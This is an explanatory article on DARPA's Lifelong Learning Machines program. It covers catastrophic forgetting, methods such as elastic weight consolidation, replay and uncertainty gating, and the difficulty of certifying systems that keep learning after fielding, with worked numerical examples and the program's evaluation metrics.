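# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program and the certification of systems that keep learning

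## Learning after fielding, forgetting, and what a certificate claims

A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. During training, a procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the system, called parameters or weights, until the system's outputs fit the examples. In most products, training ends before the product reaches a user. Some systems keep adjusting their parameters while in use, which researchers call continual learning. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, called it lifelong learning when it announced its Lifelong Learning Machines program (L2M) in 2017.

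A machine that learns on the job can cope with situations its makers never thought of, but it can also lose abilities it had when it was delivered. This learning complicates approval for use, because approval rests on evidence that engineers gathered before the learning took place.

### Frozen, reissued, or still learning

In a frozen system, the learned parameters do not change after fielding. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, mentions one such system in Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The newest standards for airborne collision avoidance replace hand-built scenario logic with risk models produced by machine learning. These models were learned during development and stay fixed in flight.

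Many developers go further and retrain the system, collecting data from the field, training a new version offline, testing it and issuing it as a replacement. Users get a series of frozen systems. The FAA wants each new version to go through safety assurance, so a developer can reissue only as fast as the assurance work allows. Retraining is also expensive. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the old and new data, because training on the new data alone does not work. Hava Siegelmann, who ran the DARPA program, complained in DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) that extending a system to a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service, an approach she called "just not scalable".

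A system that keeps learning changes its behavior after fielding in response to what it encounters, without an engineer intervening. The FAA calls this "learning AI", as distinct from "learned AI", and treats it as a research topic, reasoning that nobody can qualify each version separately. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or take place in the operating environment.

A fielded system can change its behavior without changing its weights, by storing records of what it has encountered and consulting them later. An update is therefore any change to the system's parameters or stored memory that can change its behavior.

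A system can change its behavior in operation without learning, though. Aircraft have long used gain scheduling, in which a flight controller switches between settings that engineers fixed in advance for different flight conditions. Engineers could list and check every setting before the first flight. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, counted this as only a partial form of adaptive control. Controllers with true learning algorithms had not been deployed commercially after five decades of research, which Jacklin attributed to the certification process.

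### Why new training overwrites old skill

Neural networks learn mostly by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on the current examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. A system with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show what goes wrong.

Suppose the system performs task A perfectly when the weight *w* is 2 and task B perfectly when *w* is 6. Let the error on each task be the squared distance from the right value, (*w* − 2)² for A and (*w* − 6)² for B. The system has already learned A, so *w* starts at 2. Each training step on B subtracts the step size, 0.25, times the slope of B's error, 2(*w* − 6), which closes half the remaining distance to 6.

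| Point in training | Weight | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned, B not started | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| One step on B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two steps on B | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Three steps on B | 5.5 | 12.25 | 0.25 |
| B learned | 6 | 16 | 0 |

Nothing malfunctioned. The rule for each step contains the number 6 but not the number 2, so the error on A does not affect how the weight changes. The first two steps cause more than half of the damage.

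Forgetting can happen even when a system has room for both tasks, unlike a single weight that would have to be both 2 and 6. Suppose a system has two weights, *u* and *v*. Task A uses only *u* and requires it to be 2, while task B requires *u* + *v* to be 6. The values 2 and 4 solve both tasks. If the system starts with both weights at zero and learns A first, it reaches *u* = 2 and *v* = 0. The sum is then 4 too low for task B. Because both weights count equally toward the sum, gradient descent raises them equally, to 4 and 2. This solves task B but raises the squared error on A from 0 to 4. If training had alternated between examples of A and B, the weights would have settled at 2 and 4, with no error on either task.

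Real networks behave the same way. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets a first task while learning a second can learn both when the training interleaves them, so limited capacity is not the cause. They also recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. The loss was so much worse than human forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described it as "catastrophic", and a sharp loss of skill on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones is still called catastrophic forgetting.

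Later networks still forgot old tasks when they learned new ones. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained networks on one task and then another, comparing older and newer training methods. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and remembering the old one. They also compared activation functions, the formulas that units apply to their inputs, and found that the ranking changed with the tasks and with how the two tasks were related. This second result is more worrying for an assessor, because a design that forgets little on one pair of tasks may forget a good deal on another.

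Interleaving old and new examples is the obvious remedy for forgetting, but it is hard for a fielded system to do because its examples arrive in whatever order it encounters them. A vehicle that spends three months in snow encounters no summer dust, and it can practice on dust only if it has kept the old data or can generate similar data. Keeping and rehearsing all the old data takes storage and computing time.

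### Stability against plasticity

The other way to protect task A is to make the weights harder to change. In the one-weight system, training on B could minimize (*w* − 6)² plus a penalty of 3(*w* − 2)², which grows as the weight moves away from 2, the best value for A. The weight then settles at 3, where the error on A is 1 instead of 16 and the error on B is 9 instead of 0. A heavier penalty would lower the error on A further and raise the error on B.

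The stability-plasticity dilemma is the conflict between a network's capacity to keep skills (stability) and its capacity to gain new ones (plasticity). *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) attributes forgetting to this dilemma, since large weight changes disrupt what the network has learned and weights that hardly move block new learning.

The dilemma is less severe when different skills depend on different weights. In the two-weight system, task A does not use *v*. If training on B holds *u* at 2 and moves only *v*, the system reaches *u* = 2 and *v* = 4 and loses none of its skill at A. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea by slowing learning on the weights that matter most to old tasks and leaving the rest freer to move. With this method, a network learned several Atari games one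 after another and kept its skill at games it had not played for a long time. However, the method has to estimate which weights matter, and a network that has learned many tasks may have few unimportant ones left.

Networks can also lose plasticity when nothing is done to protect what they have already learned. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023) treats this loss as separate from forgetting and shows that it occurs even in linear networks, which are about the simplest kind. The two are hard to separate in experiments because most studies of forgetting use networks that are also losing plasticity, and both lower the scores.

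Loss of plasticity and loss of stability pose different problems for an assessor. A system that has stopped learning still behaves roughly as it did under test, but conditions may have changed since then. If a system learns easily and forgets easily, its test results no longer describe how it behaves, and it may be hard to tell when that change happened. Much of the research presents tasks one at a time with marked boundaries between them, and van de Ven and colleagues point out that some methods need the boundary as a cue to save what the network has learned. Outside the laboratory, conditions often shift gradually, so there may be no natural point at which to stop and test again.

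### What a certificate asserts

An authority that certifies a machine asserts that a specific configuration meets a required level of safety in a stated use, and that the evidence is good enough to support that claim. If any of these parts is missing, the claim means little. No one can check that "the drone is safe", for example, without knowing which configuration, use and level of safety are meant.

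Aviation has the most explicit version. The US Department of Defense's airworthiness instruction (DoD, 2024) defines airworthiness as the "property of an air system configuration to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved usage limits. The property belongs to a configuration, not to a product name or a manufacturer. Before flight, the airworthiness authority must describe that configuration and its operating limits, and someone authorized to do so must accept the remaining risk. The DoD then requires its organizations to identify, verify and audit changes to the configuration for the rest of the system's life. An authority that wants to rely on another's approval must first address any differences in configuration, intended use or operating environment.

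US civil rules are similar. In the Code of Federal Regulations, a *type certificate* includes the design, its operating limitations and the regulations it complies with. The *type design* consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, along with the materials and processes that determine its strength. For a neural network, the natural counterpart of the drawings is the list of weights.

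This is already a problem for frozen networks. In ordinary engineering, a designer can justify each detail of a part by tracing it to a requirement. The FAA concedes that learning breaks these links, because thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic cannot be traced to any requirement. Assessors therefore have to rely more on how the network behaves in tests, which makes it very important that the network in service is the one they tested.

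*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the August 2026 text of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, with some special categories for matters such as noise, and a major change needs supporting data and a showing of compliance. An engineer who swaps a bracket can often tell from the drawing which kind of change it is, but nobody can classify a network update by reading a list of altered weights. Someone has to run the updated network first, so some testing is needed just to decide how much more the update requires.

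*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA by NASA and Honeywell, traced the conflict to the existing standards' assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behavior before operation. A system that learns as it runs strains this assumption because its behavior can change after it has been verified. The study found the question of approval very hard to answer for adaptive systems in general but manageable for a specific one, and it recommended starting from requirements on the whole system rather than on its software alone.

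### The argument and its evidence

Test reports alone do not explain why a system is safe enough for a stated use, so engineers in several safety-critical industries write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The term also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, uses "safety case" only for an assurance case about safety. The writer of an assurance case starts with one broad claim and splits it into narrower ones. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes continuing until evidence can support each one directly.

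Take a warehouse robot that must not run into people. The top claim might be that this model of robot, with this version of its weights, carrying loads up to a stated limit in aisles of a stated width, hits people no more often than some agreed rate. Below it sit the claims that the robot detects a person in time, that its brakes stop it within the distance left, and that a worker can shut it down. The evidence under these claims comes in different kinds:

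- Test evidence records what the system did in situations that someone chose, and it reaches no further than those situations.
- A statistical bound turns a sample of runs into a limit on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence, provided that later runs come from the same conditions and the same system.
- A formal proof shows that a property holds in every case that a mathematical model allows. It covers the real machine only as far as the model matches it.

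*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, adds records from actual use as another kind of evidence. These records are realistic but easy to read too much into, since a year without a recorded injury may mean that the robot was safe, that it was rarely near people, or that it was lucky.

Suppose the robot keeps learning, and an update alters the part of its network that recognizes people. The brakes have not changed, so a proof about stopping distance that does not depend on the network still holds. But the detection tests were run on the old weights, so they no longer establish the detection claim by themselves. They may still be informative, and if there is a limit on how far the behavior has moved, an assessor can calculate how much they still support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists online adaptation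 among the changes that can make a claim lapse without an obvious failure. It asks developers to connect each change to the particular claims and tests it affects, but does not ask for full recertification after every observation.

That is workable when changes are few and deliberate. Suppose instead that the warehouse runs fifty of these robots, and each one learns overnight from its own day. After thirty nights, the fleet has produced 1,500 new sets of weights. The authority examined only one set, which no robot still runs, so it is unclear which configuration the certificate should name.

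## What the DARPA program asked for and what its teams built

DARPA set out to build machines much like these robots. When it announced the program in March 2017, Siegelmann, the program's first manager, wanted systems that learn from new situations while they work and become more reliable as a result. DARPA said they were to do this within preset limits "that the system cannot override".

DARPA planned four years of work in two technical areas. Teams in the first would build complete learning systems, along with ways to monitor them, limit how far they could adapt and intervene when necessary. Teams in the second would study how living things learn and look for principles that engineers could copy. FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations* reported that DARPA excluded research that would only make small improvements to existing practice, and that its interest extended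 to organisms without brains. SRI International, a research institute in California, won a contract in January 2018 for about $1.07 million, with an option worth about $1.10 million for a second phase, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018).

DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (May 2018) introduced some of the teams. A group at the University of California, Irvine planned to imitate how the brain divides memory between the hippocampus and cortex. Tufts University took salamanders, which regrow lost body parts, as a model for robots that could alter their own structure. The University of Wyoming wanted a system that would use context to pick out stored memories and recombine them. At Columbia University, Hod Lipson's team had already trained a neural network to reproduce itself. This is hard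 because the network it has to copy changes as it learns, and anyone testing a system that keeps learning has a similar problem.

In July 2018 Siegelmann, in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, listed five core capabilities:

1. Continual learning: the system learns during operation, from data that does not arrive as a well-mixed random sample.
2. Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances: it applies old skills to new situations without losing them.
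3. Goal-driven perception: it chooses and interprets its inputs with the mission in view.
4. Selective plasticity: it balances stability against plasticity and knows when to learn.
5. Safety and monitoring: its behavior stays correct while the system goes on changing.

The first four describe a better learner, but the fifth is the one an approving authority needs. Even writing a test for it is hard, because someone has to define correct behavior for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

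### From a walking limb to five integrated systems

In an early success for the program, Francisco Valero-Cuevas and colleagues at the University of Southern California built a robotic limb driven by tendons, like an animal's. According to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), the limb learned a walking task after five minutes of "unstructured play" and could recover when something disturbed its balance. During play, the controller moved the limb at random and learned which motor commands produced which motions. It then attempted the task and used data from those attempts to refine what it had learned.

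The USC team later extended the method to a simulated four-legged robot and presented the work at a workshop documented in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021). The robot trained in the air, on the floor, and under a light and then a heavy load. In each condition, it had a minute of random movement and six ten-second rounds of refinement. Its median error across the tests was below four degrees. A machine that learns a gait in two minutes can also lose or alter one that quickly, well before anyone could repeat a set of acceptance tests. Random movement is also much more worrying beside people than on a laboratory bench.

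Ted Senator had taken over as program manager by the 2021 workshop. DARPA had funded some 30 groups in the first phase, and for the second it wanted their components combined into complete systems. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the five systems that resulted.

| Lead organization | Simulator | What the system had to do | Main defenses against forgetting |
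|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania (UPenn) | AI Habitat, household interiors | Recognize and search for household objects | Shared and task-specific factors |
| Teledyne Scientific | AirSim, drone flight | Recognize emergency vehicles and traffic equipment | Learning gated by uncertainty |
| HRL Laboratories | CARLA, road traffic | Drive a car or motorcycle, in the correct or the opposite lane | Penalties on weight changes, and replay |
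| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer, open terrain | Find targets and collect objects while avoiding hazards | Sparse networks and signals that control learning |
| SRI International | StarCraft II, a strategy game | Fight and gather resources in short games | Replay of generated experience |

HRL supplied three of its system's eleven components, and seven partner institutions supplied the other eight. All five systems did their reported learning in simulators, so the program's integrated tests provide little evidence about learning in a real vehicle. The Teledyne and HRL contracts ended in March and May 2022.

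Siegelmann's fifth capability had become less prominent by then. Baker and colleagues define lifelong learning by three conditions: continuous learning, transfer and adaptation, and scalability. They call these conditions necessary and sufficient, so a system can meet the definition without obeying any safety limit. The program's five metrics do not measure harm directly, although a task's score may include a penalty for collisions, as HRL's did. At the 2021 workshop, HRL listed a separate measure of safe adaptation, "Learn Burn", but gave no score for it in its results table.

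### The update cycle that HRL called unacceptable

In his slides for DARPA's workshop, Praveen Pilly, who led HRL's project, diagrammed the usual retraining cycle for a fleet of self-driving cars. A car logs the experience that led up to a surprise. Engineers then retrain the base model, "test and verify all core capabilities", and send out a software update several weeks later. Pilly headed the diagram "Current CONOPS (unacceptable)", using the military shorthand for "concept of operations". In an earlier version, in Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, he described the cycle more mildly as "not sustainable without automated continual learning".

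There are good reasons to want a shorter cycle. In HRL's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*, Pilly (2022) objects to the growing cost and the downtime of retraining, as Siegelmann had. SRI's Aswin Raghavan also gave the workshop military reasons: adversaries change tactics on purpose, and a platform that has to stay hidden has difficulty collecting data for training elsewhere.

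But during verification, engineers gather the evidence needed to certify the new version. A car that learns on the road skips both retraining and verification. Pilly's slides do not show how the several weeks are divided between the two. Faster learning methods could shorten the cycle without removing the check if retraining takes most of that time. But if verification takes most of it, on-board learning is fast largely because nobody verifies the result.

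Next to the diagram, Pilly listed three challenges: learning new conditions without losing old skills, storing less data, and retraining less. Verifying what the car had learned was not among them. HRL did consider safety. Its system had reflex and instinct components to prevent harm during learning, and Pilly asked on the last slide when a user would trust such a car enough to give it full autonomy, but the talk left that question open.

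### Making important weights hard to change

A certification authority could be less concerned about skipped tests if the learning method guaranteed that performance on old skills stayed within a known margin. The program's methods differ in what they hold constant and in whether anyone can quantify the remaining change.

Elastic weight consolidation, the method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues that slows learning on important weights, was already well known when the program began. While a system learns task B, the method minimizes

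loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *a*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and *F*ᵢ is its importance for A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Pilly derives the penalty from rehearsal. If the system still had its examples from A, it could run them through the network at every step and penalize any difference between its old and new answers. As long as the weights have barely changed, a quadratic formula approximates that difference without the examples. The formula requires the Fisher information matrix, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, so the method keeps only the importance values *F*ᵢ, the million entries that pair each weight with itself.

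Discarding the other entries makes the penalty less accurate. Suppose task A requires two weights to add up to 6, and the error is the square of how far their sum is from 6. If new learning raises both weights by 1, the error is 4, but a penalty that treats the weights separately adds 1 for each, for a total of 2. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the error is 0, but the penalty is still 2. With a thousand such weights all rising by 1, the simplified penalty would be only a thousandth of the error.

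Elastic weight consolidation preserves old answers only approximately, and only while the weights stay near their old values. It sets no guaranteed limit on how much the system's behavior can change. If the new task's training loss outweighs the penalty for changing the weights, they move anyway, and the size of the penalty is not a reliable measure of how much skill the system has lost.

HRL's Sliced Cramer Preservation has the same form but calculates importance differently. Instead of trying to keep the network's answer to each old example, it tries to keep the overall distribution of outputs at a chosen layer. Pilly reasons that shifts within a category are harmless and that preventing them wastes capacity the network could use for new tasks. To compare an old distribution with a new one, the method uses the Cramér distance, whose square is

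∫ (*q*₀(*t*) − *q*₁(*t*))² d*t*

where *q*₀(*t*) and *q*₁(*t*) are the shares of old and new outputs that lie below *t*. This works for outputs along a single line. A layer's outputs have many dimensions, so the method projects them onto lines in many directions, the "slices" of its name, and averages the results. A weight is important if a small change in it shifts these curves a lot. Like the earlier method, this one relies on a small-change approximation and ignores pairs of weights.

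In HRL's experiments, it forgot roughly 25% less than elastic weight consolidation and a related method, and did about 30% better on new tasks. But its looser target is a drawback for a safety argument. Suppose a detector scores a pedestrian at 0.9 and a bush at 0.1, and further learning swaps the two scores. The car would now brake for the bush instead of the pedestrian, but the distance would be zero because the distribution of scores is unchanged.

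The protection also depended heavily on its settings. When HRL removed a refined version of the component from its driving system, the system forgot no more than before. Three months later, in a simple grid world, removing it caused severe forgetting. Pilly suggests that too strong a penalty can itself cause forgetting, because importance values tend to be highest in a network's last layers and the penalty pushes changes into the early ones. An assessor would have to know that the penalty strength, λ, was right for tasks the system had not yet encountered.

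### Rehearsing stored or invented experience

Replay mixes old examples, stored or generated, with new ones. Pilly reports an experiment in which a network learned to predict the next frame of six Atari games, one game after another. Its error on old games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with generated replay.

SRI built its system around generated replay. In *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*, Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) pair each skill with a generator, a model that produces the kind of input the skill handles, and call the pair an eigentask. The system selects a skill by estimating how well a new input fits each generator, so it doesn't need a label identifying the task.

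The system alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, it works on the current task and fills a buffer with recent experience. If it is learning to act, it also borrows from its old skills: with some probability it lets the best-fitting old skill choose the next action, and this probability shrinks as the new policy improves with training. Once the buffer is full, the sleep phase begins:

1. The system makes a copy of its current model.
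2. The copy generates inputs that resemble old tasks and answers them with its old skills.
3. The system discards generated examples about which the skill is not confident, because generators with little training produce noise.
4. It trains the model on a mixture of new experience and the remaining generated examples, then empties the buffer.

Replay preserves behavior on whatever the generators can reproduce. A situation that occurred twice in a year may never appear in the generated material. The confidence filter makes this worse for an assessor because it discards cases in which the old skill was unsure, which are often the focus of safety tests. The old model also supplies the answers, so its mistakes become training targets. Even if replay works well on average, it gives no bound on behavior.

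Sleep has a practical advantage for testing. The stored skills change in a separate phase with a definite start, when a copy of the old model exists. Engineers could compare the new model with that copy before the system wakes, and restore the copy if the new model is worse. SRI's algorithm, however, uses the copy only to generate rehearsal material, and the policy for the current task changes during the wake phase too.

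### Shared factors with separate coefficients

UPenn's system for finding objects stores what its tasks have in common separately from what is particular to each. Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, write the weights of the policy for task *t* as

θ(*t*) ≈ *L s*(*t*)

The columns of the matrix *L* are building blocks that all tasks share, and *s*(*t*) is a short list of coefficients for how much of each block task *t* uses. When a new task arrives, the system first adjusts only that task's coefficients, so it looks for a solution among combinations of the existing blocks. At longer intervals it also changes the blocks by solving an equation that balances approximations of the losses on all tasks so far, which it can update step by step without keeping old data.

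The old coefficients stay fixed while the system learns a new task, but the blocks they multiply can change, which changes the old policies. An engineer can calculate this effect exactly. If learning changes *L* by Δ*L*, the weights for old task *t* change by Δ*L* times *s*(*t*). Changing a block doesn't affect the old policy if the old task's coefficient for that block is zero, which can happen often because the training favors coefficients of zero. When the policy is unaffected, its old test results still apply, provided the system selects the right coefficients when the task comes back. Mendez and colleagues' algorithm has to be told which task it is performing.

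For the other tasks, an engineer cannot tell what the robot will do from how far the weights moved. Mendez and colleagues prove that the method converges to an approximation of the best result across all tasks, assuming that tasks come at random from an environment that does not change. The proof concerns the quality of learning in the long run, so a robot could satisfy it while getting worse at one task this week. The method avoided catastrophic forgetting on their benchmarks. Baker and colleagues report that it still forgot at first in the program's more realistic household simulator, though much less than UPenn's previous design, and that the team needed further tuning to bring the average loss to zero or better.

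### Deciding when to learn

Teledyne's algorithm controls whether the system learns at all. In *Uncertainty-based Modulation for Lifelong Learning* (2020), the algorithm first forms a hypothesis about its input, for example that an object is a van. It then measures several kinds of uncertainty and compares each with a preset tolerance. If any exceeds its tolerance, the algorithm changes its processing according to which kind it was.

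As Baker and colleagues describe it, the system proceeds with long-term learning when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, it reconfigures itself and examines the input again. When uncertainty is very high, it protects its existing knowledge and records the new information separately, from a single example if necessary. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration in which a simulated drone gave each unfamiliar object its own label. A human operator then supplied a common label, and the drone merged the objects into one class.

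While the gate is closed to learning, old knowledge does not change. Once it opens, nothing limits how much behavior can change, so the protection depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. A system that is confidently wrong will learn from its error. Baker and colleagues name two further limitations. The algorithm needs a robust representation of its inputs, which in practice came from a network pretrained on large image collections, and it can tell tasks apart only if their contexts differ enough. The second is troubling for fielded systems, where the hard cases may look like familiar ones.

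Other teams controlled learning at a finer grain. Argonne's design, modeled on insect brains, used additional signals to control when and where the network learned, and sparse connections to limit how far each correction spread. Researchers from Wyoming and Vermont trained a second network to select which parts of the first should respond to an input. They tuned it in advance on many practice sequences so that later learning would do little damage. According to slides from DARPA's workshop, a classifier built this way reached 90% of the performance it would have had without learning its classes in sequence. That figure is an average over sequences like those it practiced on, and the loss on an unfamiliar sequence could be larger.

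Several of these mechanisms work better if something signals a change of task, so that the system can save an old skill or start a new one at the right time. SRI's system included a detector called WATCH, which looks for statistical changes in the environment using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of readings into another. Pilly reports that HRL's attention component recognized a change of task within ten samples and found the new task within 20 to 30. If a change is abrupt enough to notice, a detector could also warn an operator that the conditions of the original tests may no longer hold, but it does not itself preserve skills or constrain what the system does next.

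### Where the methods stand in 2026

Researchers still use and repair elastic weight consolidation. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) finds that the method systematically underestimates how important weights are, because the slopes from which it calculates importance become tiny. In a network that answers yes or no and assigns its answer a probability of *p*, the importance values scale with *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so the penalty protects a task less as the network learns it better. The paper's correction consistently outperformed the original method, but it still penalizes changes to important weights without setting a limit on them.

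Much of the recent work concerns large language models, where storage is also a problem. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) find that no setting of the penalty resolves the conflict between stability and plasticity when a language model learns tasks in sequence. They attribute this partly to the fact that each weight contributes to many unrelated concepts, so a single importance score per weight cannot isolate the knowledge that needs protection. They instead penalize changes in features, which are patterns of activity that roughly correspond to single concepts. One version stores 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for elastic weight consolidation. Features may also be more useful than weights to an assessor, since a person can sometimes say what a feature represents.

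Researchers also still use separate parameters for separate tasks. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that give each new task its own small set of changes to the model and keep these sets from overlapping, so they don't need to store old examples. If engineers keep such a set apart from the original weights, they can remove it and get the earlier model back exactly. With UPenn's shared blocks, they can recover the earlier model only if they saved a copy.

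Replay remains effective where the old data is available. In *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026), a model that learned English, French and then Spanish had an average accuracy of 62% without replay and 90% with it. When Spanish came before French, the figures were 82% and 90%. Replay almost eliminated the difference of about 20 points between the two orders, which is encouraging for anyone who has to predict how a fielded system will turn out. But storage can be an obstacle, and *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that privacy rules may also forbid keeping the old data.

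Gradient episodic memory, which predates the program's integrated systems, comes closest to setting a limit on forgetting. It stores some examples of every old task. Before each training step, it checks whether the step's direction would raise the error on those examples and, if so, substitutes the nearest step that would not. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) includes it among its comparison methods.

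Even this check can miss damage, as the one-weight system shows. After learning task A, the weight is at 2, where A's error is zero and its slope is flat. The check therefore finds no conflict and allows the first step on B, which moves the weight to 4 and raises A's error to 4. The check then detects a conflict and blocks all further movement. With steps a tenth as large, A's error would have reached only 0.04 before the check blocked the next step. Smaller steps limit the damage more tightly here, but the limit covers only the examples that the system has stored.

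## Measuring a learner across its whole lifetime

None of the program's methods guaranteed how much of its old skill a system would keep after learning something new, so the program had to measure this. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) designed the tests for the five integrated systems, working with the teams that had built them. APL scored only each system's behavior, as an outside assessor would often have to do.

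One system looked for traffic lights from a drone and another fought battles in StarCraft, so their raw scores could not be compared. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022), the specification for the program's measures, calls this variety an immediate challenge for the evaluators. They compared each system only with itself at other times or with a single-task expert, a system trained on only one task, and did not try to find the best of the five.

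### Blocks, task orders and repeated lifetimes

The unit of testing is a lifetime, one complete run of a learning system through a sequence of tasks. Every lifetime starts from the same "ready-to-deploy" state with an evaluation block, and another evaluation block follows each learning block. In a learning block, the system trains on one task. In an evaluation block, the evaluators switch learning off and the system attempts every task in the lifetime, including tasks it has not trained on yet. A lifetime therefore produces a series of measurements, each of a system that is not learning at the time.

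Tasks come in variants. In an example from Baker and colleagues, tennis and badminton are different tasks, while tennis on grass by day and tennis on clay at night are variants of one task. The three tasks in HRL's driving tests were driving a car in its own lane at midday, driving a motorcycle in its own lane at dusk, and driving a motorcycle in the opposite lane at night. Each had a dry and a rainy variant.

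A fielded system has no control over the order of its tasks, so APL used two main arrangements. In a condensed lifetime, all the training on a variant comes in one long block. A dispersed lifetime splits the same amount of training into blocks a third as long, and the system goes through all the variants three times, each time in a new random order. SRI also tested an alternating arrangement, which switches back and forth between two tasks.

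Pilly reports that HRL's condensed lifetime had six learning blocks of 46,080 time steps, and its dispersed lifetime had 18 blocks of 15,360. At 50 milliseconds per step, either lifetime contained less than four hours of simulated driving practice. Testing could take much longer. Each evaluation block had 25 drives of up to 30 seconds for each of the six variants, and a dispersed lifetime had 19 such blocks, for a total of up to about 24 hours of test driving. Retesting a fielded system after every bout of learning could likewise take longer than the learning itself.

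The outcome also depends on task order and on chance, so the teams ran many lifetimes and averaged the results. HRL's main figures come from 33 condensed and 30 dispersed lifetimes. Six variants can be arranged in 720 orders, so even the condensed runs sampled only a small fraction of them.

The teams smoothed and rescaled the scores before calculating any metrics. In its first evaluation, HRL clipped its driving scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. Clipping keeps a few odd runs from dominating an average, but it also gives the worst 5% of drives the same score as the drive at the cutoff, and those drives matter most for safety. Clipping is optional in APL's scoring software, and the sample settings in PyPI's *Metrics for Lifelong Learning* leave it off.

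### The five measures

*P*(*n*, *t*) is the score on task *t* in the evaluation block after learning block *n*. APL calculated five measures and averaged each over the tasks. A result above the threshold counted as lifelong learning.

| Measure | Calculation for one task | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | *P*(*n*, *t*) − *P*(*m*, *t*), where *m* is the last block that trained *t* | 0 |
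| Forward transfer | *P*(*n*, *t*) ÷ *P*(*n* − 1, *t*), before any training on *t* | 1 |
| Backward transfer | *P*(*n*, *t*) ÷ *P*(*n* − 1, *t*), after training on *t*, when block *n* trains another task | 1 |
| Performance relative to a single-task expert | Sum of the learner's scores while training on *t* ÷ sum of the expert's | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (Learner's peak ÷ expert's peak) × (expert's experiences to peak ÷ learner's experiences to peak) | 1 |

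Performance maintenance is the program's measure of forgetting. Suppose the system scores 80 on task A right after training on it, then 74 after learning task B and 77 after learning task C. The changes from 80 are −6 and −3, so maintenance is their average, −4.5 points on the task's own scale.

Backward transfer uses the same three scores but compares neighboring evaluation blocks. Learning B gives 74 ÷ 80, or 0.925, and learning C gives 77 ÷ 74, or about 1.04. The average is 0.98, which looks nearly harmless because the partial recovery offsets most of the loss.

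Forward transfer measures how much learning one task improves a system's performance on another task it has not yet trained on. If the system scores 20 on task B before learning task A, and 30 after learning A but before any training on B, its forward transfer is 30/20, or 1.5. This ratio does not measure whether the system then learns B any faster.

The other two measures, relative performance and sample efficiency, require a single-task expert for comparison. HRL trained its experts with the same architecture as its full system. A relative performance of 1.2 means that the learner's total score was 20% higher than the expert's over the same amount of training on the task. These totals come from the learning blocks, so they include the poor early attempts. Sample efficiency also uses the learning blocks, and compares how high each system's smoothed learning curve rose and how much experience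 each needed to get there.

### How a bad result can pass

If later learning changes a system's scores on three old tasks by +10, +10 and −15, the average change is about +1.7. The system meets the threshold for maintenance even though it has badly damaged one skill. A researcher comparing two algorithms may accept that, but an assessor cannot if the damaged skill is braking for people. APL's software saves results for individual tasks as well as the averages, so an assessor could ask for the individual results.

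Retraining can also hide a loss, because it resets the reference point. Suppose the score for a skill is 80, drops to 78 while the system learns something else, reaches only 70 after retraining, and then drops to 68. The score falls two points after each round of training, so maintenance is −2, but the total loss is 12 points.

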